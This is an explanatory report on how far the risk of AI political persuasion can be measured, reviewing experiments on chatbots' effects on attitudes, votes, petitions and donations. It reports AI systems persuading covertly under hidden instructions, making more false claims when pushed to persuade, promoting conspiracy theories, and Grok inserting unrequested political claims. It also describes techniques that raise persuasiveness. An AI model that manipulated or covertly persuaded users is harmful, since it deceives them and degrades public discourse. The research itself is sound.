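# How far the risk from AI persuasion can be quantified

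## What would have to be measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do through communication. Most research on it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can argue for a position on almost any subject and answer objections as they come. A political campaign can have such a model promote a candidate, and a government can have one write posts for fake social media accounts. A company could also change its chatbot's instructions so that it favors one side in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) describe a similar case in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

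Many academics and governments fear that persuasive AI systems could swing elections, deepen political divisions or wear down trust in public institutions. Quantifying that risk requires several separate measurements, some much harder than others.

### Persuasion, manipulation and influence operations

Writers use "persuasion" in a narrow and a broad sense. The broad sense, which is more useful here, is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or not. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of the early research, use the word similarly and divide persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion appeals openly to reasons and evidence, while manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by deceiving them or exploiting their fear.

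Real arguments often fall between legitimate influence and manipulation. A chatbot that lists six true facts in favour of a policy and omits four true facts against it gives its user a one-sided picture without lying. Jones and Bergen cite the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, researchers still disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. An experiment can show that people changed their minds without showing that anyone manipulated them, so Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, count a model's manipulative tactics separately from its effect on people.

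An influence operation is a coordinated and usually disguised campaign to shift opinion or behaviour in a target public. The term covers what the organisers do, regardless of the effect, so a network of fake accounts posting AI-written comments is an influence operation even if nobody reads the comments.

The subject here is political and civic influence, which includes influence on votes, opinions about policy, acts such as signing a petition, and attitudes to institutions and opposing parties. Fraud, product sales and emotional dependence on companion chatbots raise some of the same questions but need different data.

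### From a capable model to a damaged society

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford workshop on standards for advanced AI, gives the example of a scheme that might accept an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm but not a 95% chance, and a 1% chance of a serious harm but not a 5% chance. To place AI persuasion in such a scheme, someone would have to specify a harm and estimate its probability and severity.

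A model's ability to persuade does not by itself cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report* includes an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and classes this effect as arguably beneficial. People disagree about when a change of mind counts as a harm. Harm also depends on a series of further events, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recommends that risk analysts set out explicitly as a causal pathway from what a model can do to the damage that follows. For political persuasion, this pathway has six steps.

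| Link | What one would need to know | Data that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to persuade | How far can the model move people who do take part in a conversation or read its text? | Randomized experiments with a control group, repeated as models change |
| Reach | What share of a population receives the persuasive content? | Usage records from AI companies, view counts from platforms, surveys of users |
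| Change of attitude | How far do those people move in ordinary conditions, and how much of the change lasts? | Field experiments, with follow-up surveys weeks or months later |
| Change of behaviour | Do they vote, donate, sign or protest differently? | Records of what people did, since their own accounts may be wrong |
| Aggregate outcome | Did the election result, or the level of polarization or trust, differ from what it would have been? | A credible comparison with the same society without the AI persuasion |
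| Harm to a society | How bad is that difference? | An agreed measure of severity |

The fifth row requires a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the AI persuasion in question. In an experiment, the control group provides this. A national election happens once, with no control group, and the secret ballot hides who voted for whom.

The natural way to combine the steps in such a chain is to multiply their probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites a formula of this kind by Rodriguez and colleagues. It calculates the probability of a harmful scenario by multiplying the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if they do. With invented values of 1, 0.2 and 0.05, the result is 0.01.

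Persuasion fits this formula awkwardly because the ability to persuade comes in degrees. An analyst has to estimate how many people are persuaded and how far their views move, as well as the probability of each step. Each factor also depends on the previous ones, so it has to hold for the people and circumstances that remain at that step, and an effect measured in a laboratory may not. Velez and colleagues point out that users who bring up politics with a chatbot probably follow it more closely than most, and that people who do so seldom change their views. If so, multiplying the average effect on paid volunteers by the number of people who discuss politics with chatbots would overestimate the total effect.

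Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint about the research as a whole in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most studies of AI systems have measured acceptance among people who had already been given the message by the researchers, but campaigns spend much of their money on getting people's attention.

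Hackenburg, Hewitt, Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people and found sizable effects on acts such as signing real petitions. But they found no evidence that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour were correlated. If that holds generally, researchers can't use a shift in opinion to estimate how many people will act, and have to measure attitudes and behaviour separately.

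### Four points on a scale and four points of the vote

An effect size is the average difference that a treatment makes. Researchers express it in several units, which are easy to confuse.

Suppose researchers ask people which of two candidates they prefer, on a scale from 0 (certain to prefer B) to 100 (certain to prefer A). Those who talked with a chatbot promoting A average 48, and those in the control group average 44, so the effect is four points. To compare it with a study that used a different scale, researchers often divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average. In a divided electorate the standard deviation might be 40, which makes the effect 0.1 standard deviations. If most people were near the middle and the standard deviation was only 20, the same four-point effect would be 0.2 standard deviations.

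Researchers will also report a 95% confidence interval for the effect, say from 2 to 6 points. If they repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. The interval accounts for chance in who took part and who landed in which group, but not for differences between paid volunteers and voters at large, or between a survey and an election campaign.

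An average shift of four points on the scale could mean almost no change in vote share or a large one. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 still prefers B. If everyone moved exactly four points, only those who started just short of the midpoint would change sides, and they might be 1% of the electorate or 10%. The same average could also come from one person in ten moving forty points while everyone else stayed put.

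A change in how people rate candidates could easily be mistaken for a change in how they vote. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot promoting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The scale measured how people rated the candidates, and most of these voters may still have preferred Trump. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), which reports the experiment, includes a separate question about voting. Across all 2,306 participants, candidate preference differed by 2.9 scale points (95% interval 2.0 to 3.7) between people who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot and people who talked with a pro-Trump one. The share saying they would vote for Harris differed by 3.1 percentage points (1.7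 to 4.4), and the share for Trump by 2.2.

The two units happened to give similar numbers in that sample, but they did not in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. There, one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12% of its range. When the researchers treated one of their questions as a yes-or-no ballot, support shifted by 21 percentage points. The ratio between the two units depends on how many people are close to the line between yes and no, which varies by issue. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiments of Lin and colleagues and others, puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

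Two reporting practices add to the confusion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports movements along a 0–100 agreement scale as "percentage points". Its figure of 11.76 for one version of GPT-4o therefore means that people moved almost twelve points along the scale on average, not that twelve in a hundred changed sides. The comparison group also varies between studies. Hackenburg and colleagues compare people who had a persuasive conversation with people who did not. Lin and colleagues' figures above compare people who talked to one candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the other's, so they combine the effects of persuasion in both directions. Within the pro-Harris group alone, the share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points from before the conversation to after it.

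### When only half the people get the message

Suppose a company instructs its chatbot to argue for candidate A with 1,000 randomly chosen users and leaves another 1,000 users alone. Half of the first group never bring up a topic that lets the chatbot make its case. The other 500 hear the argument and move an average of four points toward A. The average movement across all 1,000 is two points.

Four points is the conditional effect, the effect on people who receive the message. Two points is the intention-to-treat effect, the average over everyone assigned to the treatment, including those the message never reached. A company needs the intention-to-treat effect to estimate what its new instruction would achieve, while the conditional effect measures how persuasive the conversations are.

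Comparing the 500 who had the conversation with everybody else could mislead, because people who talk about politics with a chatbot may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to persuasion. Researchers therefore keep the random groups intact and divide the two-point difference between them by one half, the share who had the conversation, which gives an effect of four points. The division is valid only if the new instruction has no effect on users who never have the conversation.

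Velez and colleagues' experiment comes close to this imaginary case. For eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of basic income whenever an opening arose. The intention-to-treat effect was 0.034 standard deviations. Assignment to that group raised the share of people who received such an argument by 51 percentage points, so the conditional effect was about 0.07 (0.034 divided by 0.51). The single open conversation in the same study had an effect of 0.36, about ten times the intention-to-treat effect. Limited reach accounts for a factor of two in that gap. The remaining factor of five must have some other cause, perhaps that a passing mention persuades less than a sustained argument.

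### Estimated, bounded, described

Evidence about the six links comes in three grades. A quantity is estimated when direct data give a number with an interval. For example, the hidden persuasion in Velez and colleagues' study shifted support on their yes-or-no measure by 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. An estimate can be imprecise, and this interval includes both no effect and an effect large enough to decide many elections.

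A quantity is bounded when stated assumptions imply a limit on it. If a chatbot's political arguments reach at most 5% of voters and change the vote of at most one in ten of those, they directly change at most one vote in 200. Calculating this limit doesn't require observing any changed votes, but the limit depends on both assumptions being correct.

An effect is merely described when it has a direction or a mechanism but no number. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that manipulative AI content could erode public trust in information systems, which is a plausible effect, but gives no estimate of its size. Caputo and colleagues suspect that some harms will remain unquantified, because damage to the information environment seems to them "inherently qualitative".

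A calculation that runs along the chain yields only a bound if any link can only be bounded, and no number if any link can only be described. Experiments can test the early links, because researchers can decide at random who talks to a chatbot. They mostly cannot test the late ones, because nobody can rerun an election or a decade of public life without AI. The question is how far along the chain researchers can estimate effects before they can only bound them, and then only describe them.

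## Survey experiments on political attitudes

Of the six links, the best data by far are on a model's ability to change the opinions of people who talk with it. They come from survey experiments, in which researchers recruit people online, ask their opinion on an issue, randomly assign them to a persuasive chatbot or a control group, and then ask again. The largest is the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which *Science* published in December 2025. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and several universities, ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. The total of 76,977 participants counts some of the 42,357 individuals more than once.

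### Nineteen models and 707 issues

The researchers recruited adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about one political issue and explained their view in writing. People in the treatment group then exchanged typed messages with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of a set position. The researchers randomly assigned the model, its persuasion strategy and whether it received personal information about the participant. After two to ten turns, participants answered the opening questions again.

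The average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with the control group. The effects of commercial models without extra training for persuasion ranged from 8.6 points for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 11.8 points for a March 2025 version. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the average across all conditions was 15.2 points. People who already agree have less room to move, so an experiment that recruits only opponents will show a larger effect for the same chatbot.

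Some participants read a 200-word message written by the model instead of talking with it. These messages shifted attitudes by six to seven points, and conversations shifted them by a further 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5. Smaller studies had not found such an advantage. The comparison does not show that the interaction itself caused the difference, because a nine-minute conversation also has room for many more arguments than a 200-word message.

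### Size, training, instructions and personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues also wanted to know what makes one model more persuasive than another, partly because the answer affects who could use highly persuasive AI. If size were all that mattered, only the few companies able to train the largest models could build the most persuasive ones.

| What the researchers varied | Change in the effect, in scale points (95% interval where given) |
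|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training | +1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 |
| Reward model choosing the replies, open models | +2.32 |
| Reward model choosing the replies, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Training on successful conversations, open models | +0.26 (no detectable effect) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a plain instruction to persuade | +2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
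| Personal information about the participant | +0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |

Several of these rows concern post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text, when developers shape how it behaves. The researchers tried two methods to make models more persuasive. In the first, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this training had no detectable effect. In the second, they trained a separate "reward model" on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This method helped open models much more than commercial ones, possibly because commercial models' drafts resemble each other, which leaves less to choose from.

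The biggest difference in the table comes from OpenAI's own post-training. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but outsiders do not know what OpenAI changed between them.

The researchers compared instructions based on eight strategies from research on political persuasion, including storytelling and appeals to social norms. Telling the model to present facts and evidence worked best. Two well-known techniques, moral reframing (tying a position to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing), did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The paper's abstract reports that prompting raised persuasiveness by as much as 27%, which here means an increase from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

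Personal information had only a small effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, despite fears since Cambridge Analytica and the 2016 elections that campaigns could win people over with messages tailored to each individual. The models received a participant's initial opinion and written reasons, and in some versions nine further items such as age, party and education. No method of using this information added more than one point. A chatbot that someone has used for months would have more information about them. Velez and colleagues point out that familiarity could also increase trust, which a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot cannot test.

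To estimate what a determined user could achieve by combining every method, the researchers used an algorithm to predict which combinations of model, training, instruction and personalization would persuade most. In the 500 conversations it ranked highest, the effect was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among initial opponents. These figures rest on few conversations compared with the rest of the study, but they are measured shifts rather than predictions.

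### More claims, and more of them false

Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. In a sample, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Of all the claims, 81% scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

Claims were less accurate in the most persuasive conditions. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% under the other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten. That implies roughly nine or ten false claims per conversation, compared with about two otherwise. With the same instructions, GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell in both experiments that included it, from 70% to 56% in one and from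 82% to 72% in the other. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Using the reward model on open models lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

The evidence suggests that false claims do not persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, its conversations were no more persuasive than when it was given the usual instruction to use facts. This is a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, too, more false claims were not associated with more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Most likely, models persuade by producing many claims and make more mistakes when they are pushed to produce them.

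The models tested tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive, but there was at least one exception. Training on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and barely changed persuasion. A developer might therefore be able to build a chatbot that is very persuasive and mostly accurate, though still one-sided.

### What was left after a month

One month after the first experiment, the researchers again asked people who had talked with GPT-4o for their opinions. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained, depending on the set of issues, so an initial shift of nine points would shrink to between three and four. The calculation covers only people who answered both surveys.

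In a small test by Velez and colleagues, a higher share of the effect lasted, though over a shorter time. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly presented it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced chatbot, and three weeks later the difference was 0.10, about 60% of the original. Both numbers have wide margins of error, so the share could be much higher or lower.

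Neither study followed people long enough to show whether the remaining effect levels off or keeps shrinking. Researchers would need at least two follow-ups to find out. The answer would help a campaign choose between a conversation in September and one in the last week before a vote.

### Candidates in three elections

Opinions about policy may be easier to change than opinions about politicians. Lin and colleagues tested this during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, in experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025. Each participant talked with a chatbot that promoted one of the two leading candidates.

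In the American experiment, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. The chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by only about 1.5 points, according to AIhub.

In Canada, 1,530 people talked with a chatbot promoting Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre before the 2025 federal election. In Poland, 2,118 people talked with one promoting Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki before that year's presidential election. AIhub reports that in both countries the chatbots moved supporters of the other side by about ten points, more than twice the larger American effect. Lin and colleagues also found large effects on Massachusetts residents' support for a ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, which few people had firm views about.

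One possible explanation is that voters' views shift more when they learn about a candidate they know less well, a pattern Hackenburg and colleagues cite from earlier research on American campaigns. This would fit the larger effect of the pro-Harris chatbot, since by 2024 Americans had heard arguments about Trump for nine years, while Harris had been the candidate for only a few weeks. But this explanation came after the results, and three elections are too few to test it.

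Accuracy again varied. In all three countries, the chatbots promoting the candidate on the right made more inaccurate claims.

### People as the yardstick

Lin and colleagues found their chatbots several times more persuasive than political advertisements had been in earlier studies, which used different participants in different years. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made such a comparison within one experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025, they assigned 12,988 people on Prolific to one of two issues. On immigration, some participants talked with a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition rate at state colleges. Others watched a 30- to 60-second video in which a human advocate argued for the same policy, and a third group watched a video with no political content.

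The chatbots had an average effect of 0.203 and the human video an effect of 0.135. The paper calls these "scale points", but the scale runs only from 0 (opposed or indifferent) to 1 (in favour), so support was about 20 percentage points higher after a chatbot conversation and 13.5 points higher after the video. These numbers are not comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' 9.4 points.

On the second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault made the human video appear as a blank page. The researchers instead compared the chatbots with a similar video from their own earlier study, which had an effect of 0.097. Adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants reduced this to 0.059, against 0.136 for the chatbots. The chatbots had the larger effect either way, but the adjustment roughly doubled their lead.

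The difference in format could account for the chatbots' entire lead over the human advocate. The advocate had a minute of video, while the median chatbot conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot and let the participant reply. The chatbots' effect on attitudes to immigration was 50% larger than the video's. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that a conversation with an AI was more persuasive than a static message by the same AI, by 41% for one model and 52% for another. A human with the same time and chat window might have done just as well as the chatbots.

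In the four experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants held typed conversations about policy with either a person or an AI, without being told which. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that the people included champion debaters and professional political canvassers, and that the AI moved participants' views about five points further than these experts did in the same format. The researchers traced the advantage to the amount of information the AI supplied. A program that can write a paragraph in a second or two can supply information more easily than a person typing. The experiments did not test how canvassers would do on a doorstep, where typing speed doesn't matter.

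An earlier meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average. According to Tadepalli, most of the wide variation between those studies came from differences in the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. Later work gives reason to expect AI to be less persuasive in many of the pooled conditions, so the meta-analysis and the expert study can both be right.

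### Agreement on direction, disagreement on size

In all of these experiments, people moved on average towards the position the chatbot argued for. The size of the shift varied widely, even after allowing for the different units.

| Experiment | Participants | Outcome | Effect of one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | UK adults, many policy issues | Agreement, 0–100 | 9.4 points; 15.2 among opponents |
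| Lin and colleagues, United States | Supporters of the other candidate | Candidate preference, 0–100 | 3.9 points for Harris; 1.5 for Trump |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | Supporters of the other candidate | Candidate preference, 0–100 | About 10 points |
| Chen, Kalla and Le, August 2025 | US policy, two issues | Share in favour of the chatbot's position | 20 percentage points (immigration); 14 (minimum wage) |
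| Velez and colleagues, survey on Prolific | Chatbot argued against the participant's view of basic income | Three-question index | 0.56 or 0.82 standard deviations, depending on the model |

The AI Trials Observatory, which Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg launched in November 2026, reviews randomized trials of how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs as new trials appear. Velez and colleagues cite its average for conspiracy beliefs, a reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. That is within the range of the political results, but the task is different because a chatbot arguing against a conspiracy theory normally has the facts on its side.

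Experiments have given conflicting results about why chatbots persuade. The instruction that worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues was to use facts and evidence. Chen, Kalla and Le gave their models the same instruction and found no overall benefit. In a second experiment in November 2025, with 6,157 people, the instruction raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.174 to 0.203 and lowered that of GPT-5 from 0.204 to 0.110. The researchers also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change, while urging people to take a concrete action had a strong one. But the attitude change may have come first, since a chatbot may be more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who has already begun to agree.

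Experiments that remove facts also suggest that facts matter for persuasion. When Lin and colleagues told chatbots not to use facts, the chatbots persuaded less. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, compared eight versions of a chatbot, and only the one without facts and reasoned counterarguments was clearly weaker than the standard version. Cutting the length of the replies by about half did not detectably reduce persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le object that a ban on facts may make a model worse at conversation in general. The findings are still compatible, because current chatbots rely on facts without being told to. Removing facts takes away most of what a chatbot has to say, while asking for more may add little or turn the conversation into a lecture.

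This dispute affects the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. If newer models no longer persuade by making many claims, they could become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding applies to the models of early 2025 and may not hold for every later one.

The studies that agree are also less independent than they appear. David Rand and Hause Lin co-wrote both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, and the Observatory's founders are the first three authors of the *Science* paper. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) says that the institute's team has run dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants. Overlapping teams tend to share recruitment websites, chat software and ways of asking questions. The disagreement about facts emerged when a separate group at Yale tried the same instruction.

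### Paid attention and other weaknesses

Participants in these experiments are paid to discuss politics with a chatbot, which most people don't choose to do in their free time. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that their participants could collect the full fee after two turns but went on for seven on average, which suggests that they found the conversation interesting. This shows that people will continue a political discussion once they are placed in one, but not that they would start one, and the researchers themselves call voluntary attention a "critical bottleneck" for AI persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues that turning this ability into influence outside a study may be harder. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, discussed later, measured how rarely opportunities for such persuasion arise.

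Prolific's members are not a random sample of any country. When Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their sample to match the UK population in age, sex and education, the results hardly changed. They also cite research in which effects measured on paid online workers correlated strongly with those in nationally representative surveys. As they acknowledge, this is better evidence for comparisons than for absolute numbers. If one prompt is more persuasive than another on Prolific, it will probably be more persuasive elsewhere too, but both might have only half the effect there.

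Velez and colleagues' results suggest how much the sample can matter. On Prolific, one conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. The effect was 0.36 among registered voters from three states who had been using the researchers' chatbot platform for months. The two surveys differed in other ways, but using either Prolific figure to estimate the effect on voters might overstate it by half or more.

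Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Random assignment does not remove this problem, because someone who has just heard nine minutes of argument for a policy can guess more easily than someone in the control group. *Just the Facts* included a version in which participants learned in advance that the AI would try to persuade them. Their conspiracy beliefs still fell by 9.1 points on average. This was not detectably different from the standard version, though the margin of error allows for an effect up to six points smaller. The month-long persistence in Hackenburg and colleagues' study is also evidence that participants were not just being polite. So is the variation between strategies, since participants who only wanted to please should have moved as far for a storytelling chatbot as for one that relied on facts.

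A different kind of warning did reduce persuasion in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). Across two experiments with 3,208 people, short warnings about AI cut its persuasive effect by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). The size of the effect therefore depends partly on what people currently believe about chatbots. It could shrink as they learn more, or grow if they come to trust chatbots as they trust a search engine.

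The last weakness is that participants hear only one side. They talk to one chatbot and answer within minutes, whereas a voter hears from both parties, the news and family. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which new information moved people in its direction largely regardless of party or starting beliefs. In one such study, messages worked just as well when people also learned that their own party's leader disagreed. But a leader's stated position is much weaker opposition than a second chatbot with its own 25 claims, and none of the large experiments described here exposed the same person to chatbots on both sides.

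All of these experiments also test a narrow kind of persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, includes building relationships, capturing attention and spreading new ideologies in persuasion, and considers AI's present ability in these areas much harder to judge than in mathematics or computer security. Results from a short conversation about one policy could overstate AI's effect on a typical voter and still miss its most important effects.

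### Forecasting from model size

Hackenburg and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points to the effect, across models that differed in size by a factor of more than ten thousand. A curve fitted the data no better than a straight line, so there was no sign of the effect levelling off. If this trend continued, a model trained with a hundred times the computation of the best models of early 2025 would have an effect 3.2 points larger than their 10.6.

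The line is much less certain for the models that used the most computation, which matter most for forecasting. Most of the evidence for it comes from open models that the researchers had all given the same post-training, and among these each tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points (1.4 to 2.3). Among models with their developers' own post-training, the figure was 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.9), so a hundredfold increase could mean anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of nearly four. The computation figures are also partly guesswork, because companies do not publish how much their models used. Seven months of post-training changes at OpenAI made a bigger difference than the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation.

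General ability is not a reliable substitute for model size in predicting persuasiveness. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported a score of 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, about double the score of OpenAI's o3 from April. Yet Grok 4 came last in both of Chen, Kalla and Le's overall rankings, and Claude models came first. The same experiments give weak evidence that newer models are more persuasive. Both included Grok 4, so other models can be measured against it. On the minimum wage, GPT-4.1 was one percentage point less persuasive than Grok 4 in August 2025, and GPT-5 was almost four points more persuasive in November. Claude's lead over Grok 4 rose from about three points to six. The evidence is weak because each figure has a margin of error of two to three points, and chatbots argued both sides only in the second experiment.

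Chen, Kalla and Le go further and conclude that recent gains in general capability are driving a substantial increase in persuasiveness. They base this mainly on a comparison with an earlier study, which used Claude 3.5 and found AI no more persuasive than campaign material, whereas the newer models were more persuasive than campaign material. But newer models differ from older ones in post-training as well as capability, and the experiments cannot separate the effects of the two.

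A forecast based on model size would also overlook people who can persuade using small models. Hackenburg and colleagues report in a preprint that the reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about six points to about nine. This made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Many models as small as Llama 3.1 8B can run on a laptop.

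## Experiments on behaviour and on manipulation

The attitude experiments end once participants report their opinions on a slider. The effects on society depend on what people do afterwards, and whether an AI system has harmed someone depends on how it changed their mind and whether they are worse off for it. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured actions as well as opinions, and a few tried to separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion.

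### Petitions and donations

In the petition study, Hackenburg, Hewitt, Tappin and colleagues recruited UK adults for one experiment in September 2025 and another in March 2026. Each participant talked with a chatbot for about seven minutes. Some talked with a chatbot instructed to get them to sign a real petition without revealing that aim, while a control group talked with one about a neutral subject such as recycling. The petitions came from established campaign groups, on causes such as electoral reform, asylum seekers' right to work and the treatment of pigs on farms. The researchers counted people as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the campaign group.

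The persuasive chatbots raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Between the two experiments, the researchers changed the models, two of the eight petitions and most of the instructions, so the larger effect in the second could have several causes.

The first experiment also measured acts that required money or effort, and the effects on these were smaller. Participants gave the campaign group an extra 4.9% of their bonus, or about eight pence. They could also raise money for it by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The chatbot added only 2.3 clicks, and this result depended on a single petition. But the chatbots had mostly argued for signing, so the money or effort required may not be the only reason these effects were smaller.

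A chatbot raised more money when it asked for donations directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, whose attitude experiments are described above, also includes a donation experiment with 2,888 people. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, a professional fundraiser or, in the control group, an AI that discussed something non-political. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence, although the fundraisers' company had collected money for that charity for seven years. The fundraisers had to type rather than speak, as did the human persuaders in the attitude experiments.

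About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they donated. The effect on attitudes lasted a little better in the companion experiments, where 1.9 of the initial 12.9 points remained after five to ten months. This fading may not matter much to a campaign seeking signatures or votes, because the effect only has to last until the person signs or votes.

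These effects are conditional, since they were measured on people who were paid to have the conversation and could act on it minutes later. Part of the effect on petitions may also come from merely raising the subject, because the control group had not discussed the petition. That would help explain why very different persuasion strategies produced fairly similar numbers of signatures.

### Changing minds without changing actions

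In two experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, a chatbot's effect on people's stated support for a petition was a poor guide to its effect on whether they signed it. The first experiment tested 15 versions of the chatbot, combining five models with three kinds of instruction. Across these versions, the two effects had a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

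With so few data points, the results are compatible with true correlations as high as about 0.55 in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second. The stronger evidence for a gap comes from a question about how much participants had learned. Across the same 15 versions, learning had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on support for the petition and −0.15 with the effect on signing. In the second experiment, these correlations were 0.85 and −0.16.

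So information, which also drove attitude change in the earlier experiments, seems to have done little to produce signatures. Of the eight strategies, instructing the model to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign, with an effect of 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act had a larger effect (21.2 points), as did leading them from small commitments to larger ones (20.6). Letting the model choose among all the techniques had the largest effect, at 23.7 points.

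The researchers' explanation is that the two effects occur in different people. Opinions changed mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. Information may persuade people who don't yet support a cause, whereas existing supporters need a reason to act today. Researchers who study election campaigns make a similar distinction between persuasion and mobilization. The difference between supporters and non-supporters came from an exploratory analysis, so it still needs to be tested separately.

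*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) also found that changes in belief did not always bring matching changes in action. In one experiment, 1,272 Americans wrote a social media post about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, both before and after a chatbot argued for or against it. Three of the four models could move belief substantially in either direction, while the fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories. Arguments against a theory cut the proportion of people who said they would share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that proportion by nine points at most, and the increase was not statistically significant for any model. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

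Within each group, however, people whose belief changed more also tended to change more in what they would share, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.41. Attitude change can therefore help predict what one person will do, even when the average change is a poor guide to which chatbot produces the most action.

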